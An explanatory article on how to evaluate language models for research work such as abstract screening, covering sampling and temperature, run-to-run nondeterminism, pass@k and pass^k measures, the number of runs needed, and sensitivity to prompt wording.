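# Judging language models on research tasks: repeated runs, prompt revision and output checking

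## Models, prompts, runs and research tasks

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and researchers use them to label documents, screen literature, analyse data, write code, design experiments and prove theorems. Anyone who wants to give a model such work first has to find out whether it can do it. People commonly type in a request, read the answer and form an opinion. Such a *single-shot evaluation*, based on one output from one wording, is weak evidence because a second try or a slightly different wording can give a different answer. Trying again and rewording the request are the obvious remedies, but a researcher who keeps rewording until the output looks right may end up with a finding that is only a result of the rewording.

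Suppose a team is writing a literature review on exercise and depression in older adults. A database search has returned 5,000 abstracts, and the team must decide which belong in the review. Reading them all would take weeks, so the team wants to know whether a model could make those decisions.

### How a model produces an output

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes "the conditional probability of the next token given its context" (*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, 2026). Given the team's inclusion criteria and one abstract, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure with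 the longer text until the output is complete.

*Temperature* is a number, T, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the pick. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the software can pick only two tokens, "include" with a score of 2 and "exclude" with a score of 1. It picks "include" 73 percent of the time at T = 1, 88 percent at T = 0.5 and 62 percent at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the share approaches 100 percent. In general, a higher temperature makes the less probable tokens more likely to be picked, as *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

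The probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token joins the context for the next one, so a different token early on can change everything after it. This matters a good deal for reasoning models, which write out long working before the answer. For the same abstract, working that starts from the participants' ages may end in "exclude", while working that starts from the outcome measure may end in "include". The chance that the abstract gets an "include", q, is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that end in "include". The team sees only one word, so it can't tell whether q is 0.6 or 0.99.

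*LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for reading model outputs side by side, recommends treating responses as draws from a probability distribution where small changes in phrasing produce large differences. One of its demonstrations ran a single prompt at six temperatures. The output at temperature 2.0 was shorter than the one at 0 (382 words versus 456) and had higher lexical diversity (61 percent versus 48). With only one output at each temperature, some of that difference may be due to chance.

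Many recent models do not let a researcher remove random variation by setting the temperature to zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return an error when a direct request includes a temperature. The same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, so a researcher could easily believe that the setting had taken effect. The paper also reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. Even where the setting works, a low temperature does not guarantee consistent results. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), results at a fixed temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points between repeats, and lowering the temperature did not shrink the differences.

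### The parts of a test

The *prompt* is the full text that the model receives: the inclusion criteria, any worked examples, and the abstract. Each abstract is an *item*. One execution of a prompt is a *run*, and it yields one output. Screening the whole pile one abstract at a time therefore takes 5,000 runs, but the model screens each abstract only once, so the team can't tell how many decisions would change on a second pass. If the team packs fifty abstracts into each prompt to save money, it gets fifty decisions from one run, but they are not independent, because each decision becomes part of the context for the next.

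*Configuration* covers everything that shapes the output: the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort (how much working the model produces before it answers), the tools it can use, and the rule for reading the answer. People tend to forget the reading rule. Teams must decide how to count an output such as "possibly relevant, would need the full text", and two teams that count it differently have different configurations even if everything else matches.

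The model version is the part of a configuration most likely to change outside a team's control. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 models through about 108,000 papers that cite them. Scientific use of models released in 2019 peaked about four years after release, while use of those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half. A team that has carefully tested one configuration may have to start its next project with a different one.

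To score outputs, the team needs *gold labels*, which are answers set by qualified people or by a proof, test or measurement. Suppose two trained reviewers label a random 600 of the 5,000 abstracts and settle their disagreements. The team puts 200 of these in a *development set*, which it may use to examine the model's errors and revise the prompt. The other 400 form the *test set*, which the team doesn't look at until the prompt is final. The team keeps the sets separate because a prompt adjusted to the development set will partly fit quirks that other abstracts don't share.

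Accuracy can be misleading when few abstracts are relevant. If 200 of the 5,000 abstracts belong in the review, a program that excludes every abstract is right on 96 percent of them but finds none of the relevant ones. Screeners therefore look at *recall*, the share of the relevant abstracts that the model includes, and *precision*, the share of the included abstracts that are relevant. A common summary, F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) relies on a language model that identified AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers, with an F1 of 0.875 against expert labels. That score could mean perfect precision and 78 percent recall, or the reverse. In a literature review, the first would miss 22 percent of the relevant abstracts, while the second would miss none but include some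 irrelevant ones. These measures can also be imprecise when the test set is small. A random test set of 400 abstracts will hold about 16 relevant ones, so a single miss lowers recall by about six percentage points.

### What researchers use models for

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81 percent had used generative AI in their research. Only 20 percent regularly used a coding agent, a program in which a model writes analysis code, runs it and continues from the results. By October that share had doubled to 40 percent, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists across disciplines, nearly half of whom reported using some form of AI every day.

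Scientists' most common use of language models differs between ChatGPT and Claude logs. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. In Anthropic's logs, data analysis was the most common use, at 33.7 percent of research sessions on Claude and 48.1 percent on the company's coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Developing ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 4.2 and 2.1 percent. OpenAI's finding that 68 percent of scientists use ChatGPT for research ideas does not necessarily contradict this, because it is a share of people, not sessions. Three such messages were enough for a scientist to be counted, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？*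 (2026), a Chinese news report on the OpenAI study.

These figures give only a rough picture. The companies were studying their own customers, and the surveys drew people with an interest in AI. To protect the scientists' privacy, OpenAI's researchers saw only the categories that an automated classifier had assigned, never the messages, so the usage data also depend on how well the classifier labelled them.

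The tasks reported in published methods sections differ from those in chat logs. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026) covers 50 software engineering studies that used language models for 69 research tasks. The most common were classification (17), screening (14), evaluation (11) and generating synthetic data (8). The type of task affects how much testing is warranted. A writer who asks a model to polish a paragraph reads the result and discards it if it is bad, but when a model screens 5,000 abstracts, its outputs become the data and no one will read most of them.

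### How an output can be checked

According to 智东西, 45.4 percent of respondents in the OpenAI study named the time it takes to check and correct outputs as a difficulty, more than named any other. The difficulty of checking varies greatly between tasks, and it depends more on the kind of check available than on the subject matter.

A qualified person could supply the answers, or labels, for screening, classification and extracting facts from papers. Once the labels exist, scoring a model against them takes almost no effort. But the labels cover only a sample, so the team has to infer how well the model did on the other 4,400 abstracts. The score is also less reliable where the reviewers were wrong or disagreed.

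Running a test suite shows within seconds whether a program passes, and the tests can be repeated as often as needed, but they cover only what their writer thought to test. Data analysis is harder to check this way because code can run without errors even when the analysis is inappropriate. For example, a script that silently drops every participant with a missing age will finish and print a plausible coefficient. A statistician still has to judge whether the analysis was the right one.

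**Formal proof.** A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions. This check is much stronger than any other, and a proof that passes it establishes the theorem no matter how many other attempts failed. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician intended.

**Expert judgement.** Research ideas, literature syntheses and most experimental designs have no answer key, so experts have to score them. Running an experiment may eventually show whether its design was good, but this is slow and happens for few designs. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists already have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Some researchers use a second model, an *LLM judge*, to do the scoring, but its scores then need checking against expert labels.

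The usefulness of repeated runs also depends on how the output can be checked. With a proof assistant, a team can run the model a hundred times and keep a proof that passes. With unlabelled abstracts, the team can't tell which run is correct, so it has to rely on the quality of a typical run.

### What "good at this" can mean

Asking whether a model is good at screening can mean asking whether it can ever do the task. One valid proof in a hundred attempts shows that a model can prove a theorem, but one correct "include" doesn't show that it can screen, because a coin flip would be right half the time. A single failure is poor evidence too, since the run may have been unlucky or the prompt bad. A claim that a model cannot do a task is only as strong as the effort made to get the best performance it is capable of, which is called *elicitation*.

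The team screening the abstracts mostly cares about dependability, meaning how often the configuration it will use gets the right answer across the whole range of items. A recall of 90 percent means losing 20 of the 200 relevant studies. Consistency alone does not make a configuration dependable, because it may wrongly exclude the same abstract in all ten runs.

Whether a configuration's error rates are acceptable depends on what the study claims to measure. To find out which papers had used a model rather than only cited it, Trišović had GPT-4.1-mini classify citation sentences. Against hand labels, it had a recall of 57.6 percent and a false positive rate of 6.0 percent. A screening team would reject a tool that missed four in ten relevant items. Trišović argues that this recall is acceptable because the study concerns the shape of each model's rise and decline, scaled to that model's own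 peak, so missed papers lower the whole curve without changing its shape. This seems right as long as the misses are about equally common in every year. If authors began to describe their use of models in ways that the classifier catches less often, the shape would change.

False positives needed separate treatment because the classifier sorts sentences, but the study counts a paper as using a model if even one of its sentences is classified that way. At a false positive rate of 6 percent per sentence, a paper with ten background citations would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false positive, if the errors were independent. Trišović applied a statistical correction for this. Without one, the study would have greatly overstated how many papers use a model, even with a respectable classifier score on individual sentences.

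### Rerunning, revising and following up

Researchers use "we iterated" to describe activities that produce quite different evidence. Rerunning the same prompt with the same configuration gives more draws from the same distribution. Ten runs on one abstract give a rough estimate of q, the chance that the model answers "include".

*Prompt refinement* is revising the prompt between runs in response to errors. Each revision creates a new configuration with its own distribution of results, so the team cannot pool results from the old and new prompts. If the model gets 85 percent of the development set right with the first wording and 88 percent with the second, the three-point difference combines the effect of the rewording with chance variation. The team cannot separate the two without running each wording more than once.

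In everyday use, most people ask the model to improve its answer within the same conversation. Liao and colleagues found that scientists follow up after about a third of their requests, asking for clarification, a check or a revision. This is sensible for a draft or a script, but it is a misleading test of the model, because each new prompt includes the conversation so far and anything the researcher has revealed in it. If she asks "are you sure?" only when she knows the answer is wrong, she reveals the gold label, and on an include-or-exclude question the model can then be right just by switching its answer. She can't do the same for the 4,400 unlabelled abstracts, because she doesn't know which answers are wrong.

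A fair test can still include a follow-up if the team sends the same one after every output, whether the output is right or wrong. The exchange is then part of the configuration, and only the final answer counts. The same applies to coding agents. If an agent writes a script, hits an error and rewrites the script six times before it reports a result, all of that is still one run.

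## Variation between runs of the same prompt

If the screening team sends one abstract to the model ten times, it may get seven "includes" and three "excludes". *Randomness In Large Language Models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, July 2026) traces the variation between identical requests to deliberate sampling, numerical rounding, expert routing and silent model updates. Setting the temperature to zero, where the provider allows it, removes only the variation caused by sampling.

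The remaining variation depends heavily on where the model runs. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* covers 4,104 experiments on eight models, all at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random number generator). Models on local machines reproduced their own outputs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent for models behind a provider's API (the interface through which programs send requests). These figures overstate the problem for a team that only reads the label, because two differently worded explanations can both end in "exclude".

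### Rounding and batching

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. The bfloat16 format, which is common in language models, cannot store 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 1 to 256 and then adding another 1 therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. A model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and a different order produces slightly different token scores.

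The same additions in the same order always round to the same result, but the order can change between runs. A provider's server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up long sums. The scores for the team's abstract therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *GYROval* (2026) recounts a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, which ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. When the lab used routines that keep the order of the additions the same for any batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Deterministic serving cuts the number of requests a server can handle by roughly a third, which may be why hosted services don't guarantee it.

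Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose "include" scores 2.00 and "exclude" scores 1.99. That gap is about one rounding step in bfloat16, so a slight disturbance can reverse the order, and at temperature zero the output then switches from "include" to "exclude". *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same effect in text labeling, where the items that flip are those with several plausible labels.

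A near-tie between tokens is more likely to occur in a long output. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, a 100-token answer would stay unchanged 99 percent of the time, but 10,000 tokens of working would stay unchanged only 37 percent of the time. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that reasoning models are affected most, because an early rounding difference carries through the working and can change the accuracy. Batch size, the number of chips and the chip version all affected the results. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, called the leftover randomness "background temperature".

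### Routing and silent updates

Many large models use mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these layers contains smaller networks, the "experts", and a router that sends every token to a few of them. The developer Schmalbach explains in *How Does Mixture-of-Experts Routing Affect LLM Repeatability?* that the router makes the same choice whenever it gets exactly the same numbers. But if two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, which performs a different calculation, so a very small difference can become a larger one.

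A separate kind of routing happens before a request reaches a model. OpenRouter passes requests to companies that host the model, and these companies can differ in their hardware and software. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos. Depending on the model, between 26 and 92 percent of the sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware at temperature zero, the labels were perfectly reproducible. The common advice to choose an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and set the temperature to zero is therefore sound only if the researcher also controls where the model runs.

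Providers can also change the model behind a name. While Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) were preparing a benchmark at Google, the company retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. They noticed and dropped the model from their results, but an outside team that kept requesting the old name might have pooled runs from two models. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) examines whether even a fixed version may behave differently at different hours or on different days. Ten runs within a minute can agree and still differ from ten runs the following week, so it makes sense to spread repeats over several days and to keep checking for changes over months.

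*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists an agent's surroundings as a source of variation, alongside sampling and hardware. For instance, a coding agent that searches the web may find a page on Tuesday that was not there on Monday.

### From unstable labels to regression results

Coqueret and colleagues illustrate these problems with a model that classifies the sentiment of corporate filings, and they examine the consequences for regressions that use the labels. Those consequences matter because labels are rarely the end product. A finance researcher who wants to know whether negative filings predict lower returns may not care if a few filings change category between runs, as long as the regression coefficient is stable.

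Basic measurement theory gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose the model gives each filing a numerical score, which is the filing's long-run average plus random noise from the run. If the researcher uses the mean of K runs as the only explanatory variable, the noise shrinks the coefficient towards zero by the factor

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2/K}$$

where σ_x² is the variance of the long-run averages between filings and σ_u² is the variance of the noise within a filing. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) supplies realistic numbers. Its researchers asked a model for a forecast from each of 6,075 survey responses, three times over, and found that about 96 percent of the variance lay between responses. A single run would then shrink the coefficient by about 4 percent, and the mean of three runs by about 1.4 percent. If only half of the variance lay between responses, a single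 run would halve the coefficient. Noise can also create a result. When the noisy score is a control variable, the regression removes only part of its influence, and another variable can pick up the rest and look significant.

Studies differ on whether variation between runs affects statistical results. Kim showed that in archival research in financial economics, measures from a single run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious significance. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran five finance and accounting tasks 50 times on three older OpenAI models and found that statistical inferences were robust even though the outputs varied. These findings are compatible because some noise in the labels won't overturn a strong effect but may overturn a borderline one. A researcher can check which case applies by running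 the labelling several times and fitting the regression to each set of labels.

Wang and Wang also found that combining three to five runs greatly improved consistency. This doesn't guarantee better accuracy. If the model gets an abstract right 80 percent of the time, a majority vote over five independent runs raises that to 94 percent, but if the model gets it right only 40 percent of the time, the vote lowers that to 32 percent.

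### Success at least once and success every time

A researcher needs repeated runs to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k, the probability that all k are correct. Pass@k matters to a mathematician who can use a proof assistant to identify and discard the failures. A team whose pipeline has to work every night needs a high pass^k.

Suppose the team has run an item n times and c of the outputs were correct. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of those n runs, where C(n, k) is the number of combinations. The choice contains no correct run only if all k come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) ways for that to happen. So

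$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For all k runs to be correct, they must all come from the c successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With six runs, five of them correct, and k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four runs. Only one run failed, so no choice consists entirely of failures and pass@4 is 100 percent. Five of the 15 choices avoid the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 percent. The single-run accuracy is 83 percent. The same six runs thus support three very different scores, as do most other results:

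| Correct runs out of 6 | Single-run accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 48 percent, but this method overestimates on average. If runs are independent and each is correct with probability p, any given set of four is all correct with probability p⁴. The formula averages over all such sets, so its expected value is exactly p⁴. Its estimate for a single item is still very rough, as the jump from 33 to 100 percent in the last two rows suggests, but it becomes useful when averaged over many items.

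A model's average pass^4 depends on its accuracy and on how its failures are distributed across items. If a model with 83 percent accuracy has a five-in-six chance of getting each item right on any run, its pass^4 is 48 percent. If it gets five-sixths of the items right every time and the rest wrong every time, its pass^4 is 83 percent.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues applied these measures to tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family consists of an original prompt and three variants with different names, clause order or layout but the same task. The team ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, or 58,752 runs in all, without tools and with the providers' default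 sampling settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers against a reference.

The strictest score is family pass^4, the product of the four prompts' pass^4 scores. It estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it runs each prompt in a family four times. These are the results for six of the models at their highest tested reasoning effort:

| Model | pass@1 (single-run accuracy) | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
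|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra did best and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did worst. The gap between single-run accuracy and family pass^4 is 5.4 percentage points for Astra, 28.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.1 for Flash-Lite. Every model scored at least 98.5 percent when one success in 16 runs was enough. Much of the gap is arithmetic, since a model that passes each prompt with a probability of 98 percent passes all of four independent prompts only 92 percent of the time. The gap still matters when choosing a model, because Opus trails Astra by 6.6 points on single-run accuracy but by 29.4 on family pass^4.

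On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs. The other half was variation between runs, from prompts that the model failed in some runs but not others. For Astra, pass@4 and pass^4 on individual prompts differed by only 0.4 points, so it nearly always either solved a prompt every time or failed it every time, and one run per prompt would have revealed almost as much as six. For Flash-Lite the difference was 31 points. Repeating the same prompt is therefore much more informative for some models than for others. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four prompts, which suggests that the wording or the particular picture was the cause.

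Reasoning effort mainly affected consistency. At low effort, Astra's family pass^4 fell from 92.4 to 74.3 percent, while its chance of at least one success in a family stayed at 100 percent. Because family pass^4 is so strict, refusals also had a large effect on it. Opus refused in only 1.6 percent of its runs, but this lowered its score by 4.4 points.

These percentages do not carry over to research tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four runs, and they also selected the variants for failures, so the benchmark overrepresents models' weak spots, although 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the data collection. The tasks are elementary, and a model with a code interpreter could avoid some of the counting and sorting errors. Pictures also play a much larger role than in most screening or labelling: 58 percent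 of the prompts include one, and visual perception errors account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The scores do not show that models are less reliable than people. Individual human raters got 90.8 percent of the original prompts right, but nobody asked them to answer each one repeatedly.

### Repeated runs on research tasks

Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested work closer to what researchers do. They collected 100 data science questions at the University of Edinburgh from undergraduate statistics courses, and ran 41 of them 100 times each. Each answer got a score from 0 to 3 for finishing the task, matching the reference result and supplying code that runs. They measured instability as the standard deviation of a question's 100 scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

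For GPT-4o at temperature 1, instability on data pre-processing was 0 for easy questions, 0.66 for medium ones and 0.81 for hard ones. It reached 0.99 for medium visualisation questions and 1.00 for hard questions on supervised learning, such as fitting a regression. Ni and colleagues call a single run at that level "close to a coin toss", because about half of the runs succeed completely and the rest fail completely.

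A question can count as unstable on this scale even if the model nearly always answers it correctly or nearly always fails. If every run either succeeds or fails completely, an instability of 0.66 means that about one run in eight has the less common outcome, and 0.3, the study's threshold for significant instability, means that about one in 43 does. The 41 questions are spread over many task types and three levels of difficulty, so some of the figures must be based on very few questions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the study provides little evidence of how often a current model would fail. It does show that run-to-run variation can be extreme on ordinary statistical work and may not appear on easy questions.

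The results of a transport modelling study are more reassuring. In *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025) asked twelve language model versions to propose statistical models of how travellers choose between car, bus, air and rail. The researchers estimated the proposed models themselves and compared how well they fitted the data. In the main experiments, they ran each query once per language model. When they repeated one experiment five times, the fit varied but the ranking of the models was "broadly stable".

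This is evidence that a single run gives at least some information about which model is better. The results may have been stable partly because each run produced several proposals and the comparison used the best of them, which reduces some of the effect of luck. The differences between models were also often large. In the experiment that gave models the full data and step-by-step instructions, the log-likelihoods of the best valid proposals (a measure of fit where higher is better) ranged from −967.53 for Claude 4 Sonnet down to −1,030.97 for Mistral's model. Five repeats can support a broad ordering like that, but not a preference for Claude 4 Sonnet over Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached −968.29.

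The single runs are weaker support for the study's more surprising finding, that five of the models did best when they saw only a description of the data. For ChatGPT 4o, the best log-likelihood improved from −979.47 with the full data to −969.73 with the description alone. For Claude 4 Opus, it improved only from −973.34 to −972.40, a difference that could easily disappear in a second run.

### How many runs are enough

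The answer depends on whether the team wants to know the average accuracy or the reliability on a particular item. For an average over N items with K runs each, the error has two parts. Let q_i be the chance that the model gets item i right. If the items are a random sample and the runs are independent, the variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{NK}$$

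Here σ_B² is the variance of q_i between items, and σ_W² is the average of q_i(1 − q_i), the variance within an item. More runs shrink only the second term. With infinitely many runs, the team would know the model's exact accuracy on these N items but would still have to estimate its accuracy on other items.

The team can estimate both parts from two runs per item. Two runs on an item disagree with probability 2q_i(1 − q_i), so σ_W² is half the share of items on which they disagree. Suppose the configuration gets 85 percent of the 400 test abstracts right, and a second run changes 34 decisions, or 8.5 percent. Then σ_W² is 0.0425. The total variance of a single right-or-wrong score is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so σ_B² is 0.1275 − 0.0425 = 0.085.

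With one run per abstract, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.8 percentage points. Five runs per abstract reduce it to 1.5, and further runs cannot bring it below about 1.46. If the team instead used the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different labelled abstracts, the standard error would be 0.8. For a fixed number of runs, new items always estimate the average at least as well as repeats do. Repeats are attractive because a run may cost a fraction of a cent, while a gold label takes the time of two trained reviewers. However, repeats do not make up for a shortage of relevant abstracts, since five runs on the 16 relevant ones in the test set yield 80 decisions about the same 16 abstracts.

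The benefit of repeats also shrinks quickly, because five runs remove four-fifths of the variance within items. In *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, a study of brand recommendations by language models, Żatuchin (2026) found that repeats beyond the fifth added almost nothing, while spreading the runs over several languages and models helped far more.

Repeats matter more when the team compares two prompts on the same items, because some of the differences in item difficulty cancel out. The two wordings discussed earlier scored 85 and 88 percent on the 200 development abstracts. If both have the within-item variance estimated above, run-to-run noise alone gives the difference a standard error of 2.1 points with one run per abstract, so a three-point gain could well be luck. With five runs per abstract for each wording, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and the team can be fairly confident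 that a gain of that size is real on those abstracts.

A low temperature can make this kind of averaging less effective. *GYROval* cites a warning from Miller that temperature zero may only move variance from within items to between items, where repeats cannot reduce it. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them, so repeats can reduce the total from 1/4 towards 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. All of the variance, still 1/4, is now between questions. Temperature zero can also change the average score. If higher chances are more common than lower ones, in proportion to the chance itself, accuracy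 rises from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 3/4 at temperature zero. A team that will screen at temperature zero should still test at temperature zero, because it needs to know how the model performs at that setting.

Claims about rare failures need many more runs. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95 percent level solves

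$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred runs without a failure leave room for a failure rate of about 3 percent, and it takes about 300 to get down to 1 percent. For small n the approximation is somewhat too high, but the exact figures are hardly comforting: ten correct runs out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of 26 percent, and six out of six with 39 percent.

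Before the team hands the other 4,400 abstracts to the model, it needs to know how often the model fails on abstracts of that kind. It can test this by running the prompt once on each of 300 randomly chosen abstracts. If all 300 runs are correct, they show that the model rarely fails on such abstracts. Three hundred correct runs on a single abstract would show only that the model rarely fails on that abstract.

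## Variation between wordings of the same task

All 300 runs would use the same wording. The team might ask the model to "decide whether this abstract meets the inclusion criteria", while a colleague might have asked "should this study be in the review?" Both prompts call for the same decision, but the model computes its probabilities from the exact text, so q, the chance of an "include", can differ between the two. *Prompt sensitivity* is how far results change when someone rewords a prompt without changing the task.

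Running each wording twice lets the team separate this effect from run-to-run variation. Suppose the chance of an "include" is q₁ with one wording and q₂ with the other. One run of each will disagree with probability q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁). Two runs of the same wording will disagree with probability 2q₁(1 − q₁) or 2q₂(1 − q₂). Subtracting the average of these last two from the disagreement between wordings leaves

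$$(q_1 - q_2)^2$$

Suppose that, over many abstracts, repeats of the same wording disagree on 8.5 percent and the two wordings disagree on 12.5 percent. The extra 4 points come from the rewording. q may have shifted by 20 percentage points on every abstract, or the decision may have reversed completely on 4 percent of them. This calculation needs no gold labels, but it doesn't show whether the decisions got better. Accuracy may stay the same if the new wording corrects as many decisions as it makes wrong.

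### When a new wording is a new task

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing the model needs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also requires the wordings to share a scoring rubric, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

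Changing "older adults" to "people aged 65 and over" in a prompt can change the task. If the reviewers had accepted trials with participants in their early sixties, the correct answer for those trials is now different, and the team needs new gold labels. If the reviewers had always used 65 as their cutoff, every gold label stays the same and the change passes Romanou's test. Even then, it would be misleading to call any improvement prompt sensitivity, because the old prompt was incomplete and the model had to guess the cutoff. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) makes a similar distinction between prompt sensitivity and "specification fragility", which is failure on instructions that are incomplete, implicit or ambiguous.

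Adding worked examples changes more than a prompt's wording, because examples also carry information about what counts as a correct answer. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With worked examples in the prompt, it answered "yes" to nearly every clause and got 83 of 154 right. With only the rule, the clause and the question, it got 143 right. The correct answers were the same in both tests, so the 39-point gap is the effect of the different prompt design. Anyone who had tried only the prompt with examples would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

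The answer format can matter even more. Messing tested four wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent. Wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance of the overall estimate. He excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its responses were cut off before the answer. Including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70 percent.

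Open-ended tasks have no correct answer that should stay the same across wordings. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how much the creatures that models invent differ from familiar ones. Its six wordings, an original and five paraphrases, use different verbs and different terms for the creature and the planet. The paraphrases avoid words like "extraterrestrial" that would openly ask for strangeness. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 3.80 and 4.50 with five of the wordings and 6.57 with the other. The scores alone don't show whether the model is sensitive to trivial changes or that wording really suggests something stranger.

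It helps to check that paraphrases are equivalent before seeing any results. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, two judges checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and task constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped a paraphrase if either judge objected on any point, and they didn't let the tested models' answers influence the selection. The screening team could ask its two reviewers to do the same.

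### Measurements from 2024 and 2025

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests of how wording affects results, with 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks. For each of 25 tasks, they had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 paraphrases and removed the faulty ones by hand. For the other 14, they used paraphrases written by people. Wording made a statistically significant difference in 21 of the 25 tasks, and in 15 of them the models ranked in mostly opposite orders under at least one pair of paraphrases.

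Some of the edits were tiny. In a task that asked for a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 percentage points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. A wording that suits one model therefore may not suit another, even within the same family.

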